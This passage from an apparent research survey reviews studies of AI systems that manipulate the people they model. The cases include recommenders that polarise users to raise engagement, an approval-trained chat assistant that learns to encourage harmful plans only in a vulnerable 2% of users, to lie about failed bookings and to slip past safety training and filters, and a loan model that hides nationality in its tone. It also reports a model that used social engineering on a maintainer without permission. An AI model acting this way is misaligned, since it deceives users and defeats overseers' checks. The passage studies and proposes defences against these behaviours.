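| Income | 74% | Wider gap between groups in false positives | More accurate decisions |
| Reoffending | 79% | Wider gap in false positives | More accurate decisions |
| Biased text | 65% | Wider gap in false negatives | More accurate decisions |
| Toxic text | 76% | Weak evidence of a wider gap in false positives | No clear change |

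A fairly inaccurate human model was therefore enough to steer people's decisions. In each task, the harmful effect was clear on at most one of the two measures of unfairness. People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong, although similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

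The helpful explanations improved people's decisions, but they were still false accounts of the AI's reasons. They could wrong someone whose decisions they improved, given the distinction between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. They also seem unnecessary, because a system that can work out a more accurate answer could show people that answer and its source.

Security researchers have paid little attention to attacks that target the person using an AI system. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool AI models) and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

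In *When AI Persuades*, the same researchers (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) then tested misleading explanations written in ordinary language. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation from a language model. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, and their explanations argued for the wrong answer. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

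The explanation was that reason in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The explanations that best preserved trust in wrong answers tended to sound expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. People trusted wrong answers much less on easy questions than on hard ones.

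These explanations used general methods of persuasion and weren't based on a model of each reader, so the experiment doesn't show how much predictions about individual readers would add. It also measured stated trust rather than what people would do with the answers. Knowledge of the subject gave some protection. When people relied mainly on what they already knew, their trust averaged 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones, but they relied mainly on that knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

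## Recommenders and chat assistants that learn what works on each user

A video service or chat assistant can go further than Fan, Zhang and Yuan's misleading explanations because it records what each person watches, clicks on or approves of and can adjust what it shows them next. Over many interactions, it can also change what they want.

### Why planning ahead gives a reason to change the user

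A recommender usually earns its reward from engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can show a user either varied or narrow content in each round. Varied content earns a reward of 0.5 a round. Narrow content, such as videos about a single political grievance, earns only 0.4 the first time, but watching it shifts the user's tastes, so it earns 0.8 a round after that.

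| Rounds played | Total from varied content | Total from narrow content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A short-sighted recommender compares 0.5 for varied content with 0.4 for narrow content, so it shows varied content every time. A far-sighted one adds up all ten rounds and compares 5.0 with 7.6, so it shows narrow content from the start.

The recommender doesn't have to look very far ahead to choose narrow content. Designers usually set how much future clicks count with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A click one round away counts for γ, a click two rounds away for γ², and so on. If the rounds continue indefinitely, narrow content wins whenever γ is above 0.25, so even a recommender that weights each round's clicks at only 30% of the previous round's would choose it.

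Varied content would have suited the user's original tastes better than narrow content, which is worth 0.4 a round by those tastes, or 4.0 over ten rounds. A company that looked only at clicks would see them rise and might wrongly conclude that its users were happier.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some tastes might produce more engagement than others, either because a service may have more content that satisfies them or because they may be stronger. Far-sighted training is also becoming more common, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Short-sighted recommenders can still change people's tastes, since people respond to what they see regardless of why it was shown, but these recommenders don't give up immediate clicks to do so.

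### Forecasting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that, before releasing a new recommender, designers forecast how it would change its users. The forecast needs only ordinary logs, which record the items offered and the one the user picked.

1. The designers describe each user's tastes as a list of numbers, and the value of an item depends on how well it matches them. They assume that people choose by a version of the softmax rule, so a better match is more likely to get the click.
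2. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current tastes. Training adjusts the network until the estimated tastes, put through the softmax rule, make the user's next recorded choice likely.
3. To test a new recommender, a program has it offer some items, draws a choice from the estimated tastes, adds both to the history and estimates the tastes again. Many repetitions give a forecast for the whole population.

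The network has data on people's choices but not their tastes, so its forecast depends on the assumed link between the two. In simulations, the estimates stayed close to the best possible even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate version of that link. The forecast also has to cover histories that no earlier recommender would have produced, which is another case of distribution shift. Training on logs from many different recommenders would reduce this problem.

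### Safe shifts

To judge whether a predicted change is bad, the researchers needed a baseline, and they proposed two "safe shifts". The first is no change from the user's original tastes. The second, which they call the natural preference shift, is the change that would have happened if the recommender had picked items at random. Ideally, they would use the tastes of someone who could look through all the content and choose freely, but nobody can collect that data.

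Random content isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever people produce most. If a catalogue is full of outrage, a drift towards outrage would look natural.

The score estimates how much the items users chose with the new recommender would have been worth to people with the safe tastes. The gap between that value and the actual engagement measures the shift. In the invented example, ten rounds of narrow content get 7.6 in engagement but are worth 4.0 by the user's original tastes, a gap of 3.6, while varied content has no gap.

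To penalise shifts in users' tastes, the researchers trained recommenders to maximise an equally weighted sum of the items' value as judged by the user's current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed naturally.

With equal weights, the recommender in the invented example would still pick narrow content. If the user's tastes would have stayed the same with random content, narrow content scores 7.6 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 15.6 and varied content scores 5.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 15.0. To change the recommender's choice, the designer would have to raise the combined weight of the two safe-shift terms from 2 to more than 2.6. A penalty like this lowers the score for content that changes users, but a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh it.

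The penalty can also discourage changes that users would welcome. Someone who discovers opera through a recommendation has moved away from both baselines, which lowers the score. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, but they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

### What the simulations showed

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because real users' tastes can't be checked directly. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started every user near the same point. Users' tastes then drifted towards the content they expected to see. In two regions of the circle, their choices were less random, so a recommender could earn more by moving their tastes there.

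The table shows four recommenders that were trained directly on these users. The total is the sum of the three values, apart from small rounding differences.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
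| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes to a single region. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when measured by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender had the best total of the four. Planning ahead helped it keep users close to the safe tastes once its training objective took those tastes into account, much as the same human model helped both the selfish and the fair trustee in the trust game. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

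A real company couldn't train a recommender on its users so freely or look up their true tastes, so the researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained only on the learned human model. The penalised version totalled 15.52 when measured by the users' true tastes, and the unpenalised one totalled 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, probably because the logs contained few users whom a recommender had pushed so far.

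### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as changing a person's opinions to gain more engagement later. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he noticed his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, because what people do next depends partly on opinions that the recommender can't observe.

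Recommendations can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender could raise its reward this way. The recommender only has to learn that certain early recommendations tend to precede more clicks later, which doesn't require any concept of an opinion.

Whether a particular recommender does this is a separate question, which they answer by comparing it with a hypothetical one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the hypothetical recommender would ever make a different recommendation in the same situation, the real one is exploiting user tampering. In the invented example, narrow content would always earn 0.4 in that other world, so training would settle on varied content. Choosing narrow content therefore counts as tampering.

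They also argue that this differs from reward tampering, in which a system alters how its own results are scored. Most remedies for reward tampering assume that the system can't affect the thing it should be serving. But a system can affect its users' opinions, so removing the incentive to change users requires different methods.

Their simulation gave each user 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on each source. The researchers drew loosely on studies of social media to make users more likely to click on content from their own side after seeing content from the opposing side. They then used Q-learning to train a recommender on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

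With left-wing users, the recommender went through three phases.

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing content and used the clicks to work out which way the user leaned.
2. For the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing content, although these users seldom clicked on it.
3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing content, which the users now clicked on more often.

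It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose clicking habits it couldn't change, it just showed them what they liked.

The strongly left-wing user's click rates show why the middle phase could increase total clicks. This user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of right-wing ones, so each right-wing recommendation got 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one. Seven or eight right-wing recommendations would therefore lose a little over two clicks. If they raised the user's click rate for left-wing items to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, the last 15 recommendations would get about five more clicks.

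A much cruder rule got about as much reward by picking sources at random for the first ten rounds and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further cause for concern, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a mostly harmless one did almost as well. It could equally be good news, since a company could then stop tampering and lose little.

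Both simulations had the effect under study built in. In one, opinions hardened on contact with the opposing side, and the second had regions where users were more profitable. The simulations are good evidence that a system with far-sighted training will use such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

### More use and less enjoyment

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on users' tastes happens in practice. One difficulty is that a service's logs show what users choose but not what they want. Someone who watches four hours a night may be delighted with the service or may wish they could stop.

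AI companions provide some newer evidence that use and enjoyment can move in opposite directions. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that followed people over time. People sought out AI companionship more while enjoying it less. A moderately relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment, so the most extreme setting may not be the riskiest.

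A company that judged a companion by hours of use would have counted that pattern as a success. The evidence comes from research trials, not companies' own products, so it doesn't show how many users of commercial companions are affected. A company could find out by regularly asking a sample of users how much they enjoyed their conversations and comparing the answers with how much they use the companion.

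### Training a chat assistant on approval

Many chat assistants have a thumbs-up button. The feedback is useful to companies for training because it is free, reflects what customers like, and can help an assistant adapt to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what else assistants might learn from such training.

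The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by language models, and each conversation received a positive or negative rating. The researchers trained the model to give highly rated replies more often and badly rated ones less often, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used four settings.

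| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Hearing good news, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of it |
| Advice about a harmful first step, such as starting to smoke | The pleasant experience they had if they went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
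| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too, though all the models studied are now old.

Unlike the recommenders, the chat models needed almost no planning, and their conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training them to plan over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not make them much more harmful. An assistant can please someone immediately by agreeing with them, so it doesn't have to give up approval now to gain more later. Better methods for long-term training might still lead chat models to steer users gradually, as the simulated recommenders did.

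### Finding the 2% who are susceptible

Realistically, not everyone who seeks help with a drug habit would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers made only some users susceptible in a second version of the therapy setting. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and gave better ratings to sound advice.

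Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told one version of a user to resist temptation and another version, differing only in character traits, to give in. A reviewer who read a random sample of its conversations would therefore find nearly all of them fine.

Training favours an assistant that tells users apart even when only a small minority differ from the rest, as long as something in the conversation shows which group a user is in. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 98% of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets it 2% of the time. An assistant that tells the groups apart and responds to each accordingly gets it every time. The gain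 from 98% to 100% is small, but no other policy achieves it.

That clue can be indirect. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible. Nobody had built a separate model of human behavior or listed weaknesses to look for. The assistant came to treat people differently because different people had approved of different replies.

Training on ratings from paid reviewers poses less of this risk. The model usually has no information about the reviewer who will rate a reply, so it can learn only what works on reviewers in general. An ordinary user, by contrast, may describe their marriage, debts and drinking in the same conversation they rate.

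Williams and colleagues simulated the users and their ratings, and designed them to reward harmful replies. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because taking the harmful step always turned out well for the user in the short term. Testing the same training on vulnerable people would be unethical, and they argue that the result matters as long as a few real users give feedback this way. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

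### Why safety training and filtering were unreliable

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The models scored better on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity, though, so the safety training made them look safer than they were.

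One likely explanation is that the two kinds of training didn't conflict. General safety examples train a model in how to respond to harmful requests from ordinary users. The approval ratings trained it to make an exception for a recognisable minority, and it could keep that exception while doing well on everything else.

The researchers next had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training data and remove harmful conversations. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

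The filter caught much of the problematic behaviour in the therapy and political settings, but the assistant still became harmful. The conversations that passed the filter were borderline, and they rewarded the assistant for slightly more encouragement or agreement than it had shown before. Those small steps seem to have generalised into behaviour that the filter would have rejected.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the problem. It stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A considerate travel agent could ask the same question, so a filter without information about the assistant's motive has little basis for flagging it.

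The researchers had one of the trained models write private notes before replying in the therapy setting. In these notes, the model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Language models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reach an answer, so the notes are weak evidence of intent. But a reviewer who looked only for openly selfish reasoning would miss most of the harmful replies.

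### Hidden goals tested on people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested real people on hypothetical decisions. They randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional problems and to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o.

Each participant worked through three problems. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist, a subscription with hidden costs, or blaming oneself for everything. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

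- The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help that served the user.
- The manipulative assistant had a hidden target. Its instructions offered it 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. They also told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities.
- The third assistant had the same hidden target and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

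The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option, either from the good option or from another harmful one, and how often they moved towards the good one.

| Problems | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved towards the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
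| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The manipulative assistants raised the rate of harmful moves by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of problem. The effect sizes were between 0.64 and 0.68 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the reported effect sizes match those in the table.

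The list of tactics made no significant difference to people's decisions, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In their comments on the financial problems, 28.9% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative assistant without them and none for the neutral one. The difference between the two manipulative assistants was not statistically significant. At least three quarters of people in every group still called their assistant helpful. Someone without expertise in psychology could apparently misuse an assistant by putting a hidden goal in its instructions.

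Low stakes probably made people easier to sway. The products had no brand names, nobody spent their own money, and participants may have assumed that an assistant in a university experiment was there to help. But the researchers excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, some of whom might be more vulnerable.

The experiment doesn't show how much the assistants gained from knowing the individual, because all three, including the neutral one, had the participant's answers to a short personality test. The tactics did vary with the type of problem. The third assistant tried to create pleasant feelings in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about financial ones, where it more often diverted attention from drawbacks. But an assistant can adapt to the topic in this way without knowing anything about the individual user.

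Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more susceptible and found that those with lower self-esteem made worse financial decisions. This is weak evidence, because they tested 27 personal factors for each of the two types of problem and two of the 54 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

### Persuasion and personal weakness

Much larger experiments have shown that AI can persuade people without exploiting anything particular to them. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

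A project with over 76,000 participants tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, and AISI found that further training and a model's instructions affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. Most of the effect therefore came from methods that would work on people in general. In the London School of Economics news item *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the researchers say that models were most persuasive in long exchanges full of information, which are hard to bring about in ordinary life. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) similarly concludes that today's systems are more persuasive than professionals in the laboratory but probably not outside it.

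Persuasion and manipulation are different, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also distinguishes them. Tailoring is different from both. A doctor can tailor honest reasons by explaining a treatment in terms of a patient's own worries, and a false claim that supplies are running out can mislead almost anyone without being tailored. An assistant exploits a personal weakness only if it gets better results by relying on something that impairs a user's judgment, such as loneliness or a habit of deferring to confident advice.

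An assistant may also try to influence people who are in the way of its goal, even when influence isn't its task. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model was trying to solve a cyber-security challenge. Without permission, it used social engineering (tricking or pressuring people to get past security) to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

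The small benefit of tailoring in the political experiments doesn't settle how dangerous tailoring could be. People have many reasons for their political views, and an argument tailored to someone's background is different from one aimed at a known weakness. A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of participants by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 points. The simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' study were also a 2% minority.

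## Training objectives that protect the person being modelled

The chat assistant that encouraged harmful plans in 2% of its simulated users did so because its training rewarded only approval. A designer can keep an accurate model of the person and change what training rewards. The new objective can limit how much the person loses, reward the agent for getting the person what they want, or give no credit for gains that come from changing the person.

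### A floor under the person's payoff

With a payoff floor, the agent maximises its own payoff, but only among policies that keep the person's expected payoff above a set level. Suppose an investor in the trust game sends 10 of their 20 units, which the experimenter triples to 30. The table shows what a trustee whose only objective is money would do in a single round.

| Floor for the investor | Smallest share the trustee can return | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
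|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 1/2 | 25 | 15 |

A floor of 20 ensures that investing never leaves the person worse off than keeping the money. The trustee can meet it by returning a third of the tripled sum, whatever the person sends, but then the trustee keeps the whole gain from the investment. If the person sends all 20 units, the trustee receives 60 and keeps 40. A higher floor gives the person part of the gain but can be impossible to meet. If the person sends only 2 units, the two players have 24 between them, so no repayment can meet a floor of 25.

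The floor also has to cover the right period. A floor of 20 units in every round would have stopped MAX, the trustee trained to keep as much money as possible, from returning nothing at the end, but a floor of 200 over all ten rounds would not have. An investor who sent everything each time and got half of the tripled sum back would have 270 units after nine rounds, so the trustee could keep all 60 in the last round without breaking the 200-unit floor.

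In most games the agent can't calculate the person's expected payoff exactly, because it doesn't know in advance how the person will play. Bernasconi-de-Luca, Cacciamani and colleagues (2021) designed the COX-UCB algorithm for this situation in *Exploiting Opponents under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games*. It sets both a floor and a ceiling on the person's expected payoff, because players may lose interest if they lose or win too often. The agent repeats three steps.

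1. It estimates how often the person takes each action at each decision point, and calculates a range around each estimate.
2. It finds the policies that keep the person's expected payoff between the floor and the ceiling for every way of playing within those ranges. Each policy must also give every possible course of the game some small chance of happening, so that the agent keeps learning about rare situations.
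3. From these policies, it picks the one that could earn it the most if the person played in the most profitable way that the ranges allow.

The agent is therefore cautious about the person's losses and optimistic about its own winnings. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues proved that the limits hold in each game with a high probability that the designer chooses. They also proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks towards zero as it plays more games.

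They tested the algorithm on small versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker, with a floor of −0.3 and a ceiling of 0.3. In each game it played against ten randomly generated strategies rather than people, and the strategies' expected payoffs stayed within the limits. In a zero-sum game like poker, the most the floor lets a person lose is also the most the agent can win. An agent that maximises its winnings will push people's payoffs down to the floor if it can, so the designer who sets the floor is in effect deciding how much people can expect to lose.

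Learning a person's play this cautiously takes many observations. By the paper's formula, with 95% confidence and a single decision to learn, the range around each estimate is still plus or minus 51 percentage points after 100 observations. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes 10,000. Early on, there may be no policy that meets both limits for every way of playing within the ranges. The proof also assumes that the person never changes how they play, although people do.

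A floor works only for losses the designer can measure. It can protect someone's chips, but a trustee that met the floor could still mislead the investor about its plans. The floor also has to apply to each person separately. If it covered only the average customer, a company could take more from its most predictable customers and still meet the floor by taking less from everyone else.

### Working towards the person's own goal

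In an assistance game, the person and the agent share a single reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the agent has to work out the goal from what the person does. The agent gains nothing by taking something from the person, because the person's loss lowers the reward they share. Winning the person's approval for a bad result doesn't help the agent either, because the reward depends on the result.

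Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft in *AssistanceZero*. Only the person sees the transparent blueprint of the house. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't check them one by one.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both the house and the person's next actions, then plans with a search based on those predictions. Separating prediction from planning helped considerably. When paired with a simulated person, a standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn both at once built at most 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%. The researchers trained the final assistant with a human model, which they built by applying piKL, the method from *Diplomacy*, to recordings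 of five real players.

They then tested it with people. Each participant built the same house four times: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. On average, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections: if someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others itself.

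A small change to the objective could have spoiled this. During development, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

In the Minecraft work, the designers could calculate the true reward during training because they had the blueprint, but there is no equivalent for what a chat user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on written descriptions of tasks, with another model judging whether the assistant completed them. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, though it might still get one for fooling the judge.

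### When a mistake looks like a preference

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour can mistake a habit for a goal. Under the softmax rule, the earlier player with β at 4 wants to win and usually chooses paper because it is worth the most. A player with β at −4 and the sign of every value reversed would choose each move with the same probability, but this player wants to lose and usually chooses badly. An assistant should do opposite things for the two players, but it cannot tell them apart from their moves alone.

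Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity alone can't rule out even the absurd theory that people consistently work against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarises the proof.

More ordinary biases cause the same problem. Suppose someone keeps a running score for a restaurant, adding 2 points after a good meal and subtracting 1 after a bad one. They may have a confirmation bias that gives too much weight to good meals at a place they like. Or they may weigh meals fairly, but enjoy a good one twice as much as they dislike a bad one. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the general case, in which a biased user in one environment can behave just like an unbiased user in another where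 the rewards have a different scale.

The paper's remedy is for the system to intervene and watch how the person responds. To test for bias, it adapts methods that attackers use to corrupt a learner's rewards. But a successful test also teaches the agent more about the person's weaknesses. Dezfouli and his coauthors altered people's rewards to steer their choices between two squares, so an agent should at least get the person's consent before altering theirs.

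Watching someone learn may not reveal much about their preferences either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices become nearly optimal over time. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. An assistant could learn that someone likes the train best without learning whether they would rather drive or fly when the trains aren't running.

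*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that designers assume people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This would help an assistant give less weight to a purchase someone made in ten seconds, but not to a mistake they have thought about for years.

An assistance game can exploit a person by accident if it relies on a wrong assumption about how their behaviour reflects their preferences. An assistant that mistakes the sunk cost fallacy for enjoyment of a series will keep recommending the series and be rewarded under its objective as if this were help.

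### Keeping the person's options open

Another approach rewards the agent according to the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their own actions affect what happens next, so the agent doesn't need to guess the person's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants this way in *AvE* and tried the method with people operating a simulated machine by remote control.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a version that takes account of people's habits. They measure a person's power in bits as

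log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is roughly the chance that the person reaches goal g if they try, with less credit for goals that take longer, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Squaring the chances gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably.

Suppose someone can choose between four kinds of programme and always gets the one they set out to watch. Their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If autoplay keeps drawing them back to one kind, so that they reach each of the other three only half the times they try, their power falls to log₂(1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.81 bits. An agent with this objective would gain by turning autoplay off, but it would need an accurate model of the person's habits to know that.

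The drawback of ignoring a person's actual goals is that every possible goal counts equally. Losing access to the one programme they love lowers their score no more than losing one they would never watch. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version with programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to suggest code only as far as it could predict with enough confidence what the programmer would write, and to leave the next decision to the programmer. In a double-blind study, 18 people each used this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions.

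| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less and left decisions to them. But the method treats any predictable action as safe to automate, and habits are predictable, so the assistant would also complete a programmer's usual mistakes. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act for people whenever the next action is predictable. Such an agent might start the next episode for someone who keeps watching a series because of sunk cost.

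Protecting one person's options can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to empower one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27–96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had acted at random. Similarly, a scheduling assistant that books all the best meeting rooms for one manager leaves the rest of the office with fewer options. Heitzig and Potham's objective adds up power across everyone affected and gives extra weight to those who have the least, which should reduce this problem.

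### Removing the reward for changing someone

Some designers try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by influencing the person, rather than trying to define a good outcome for them. The simplest way is to train the agent only on short-term rewards, which was enough to make the recommender in the earlier example choose varied content.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) makes short-sighted training more useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to maximise

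immediate reward + approval

at each step, ignoring all later rewards. The approval comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be in future without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without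 using nationality.

The method failed when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and based approval on its decision, and the hidden signals came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines intermediate cases, since MONA's protection may weaken gradually as approval depends more on results. For a recommender, approval would have to reflect whether a video seemed good for the user when it was offered, not whether they watched more the following week.

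Farquhar, Varma and their coauthors acknowledge that MONA can't prevent an agent from exploiting someone in a single step. Flattery works in one message, so MONA would have done little to stop the approval-trained chat assistants from flattering users. MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer, and it rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. The researchers tested it only in simulations and thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

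Short-sightedness can even encourage some bad influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. A short-sighted recommender ignores that loss. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

Path-specific objectives let the agent plan ahead but exclude gains that come from changing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. The designer estimates how the delicate part would have developed anyway, and training scores each action as if it had developed that way.

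In the paper's simplest example, an agent fetches an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific agent scores that plan as if the person were still standing there, so the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

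For the recommender, this means scoring narrow content by the user's original tastes, so varied content scores higher. Extra engagement could outweigh the penalties based on safe shifts, but it doesn't count under this objective.

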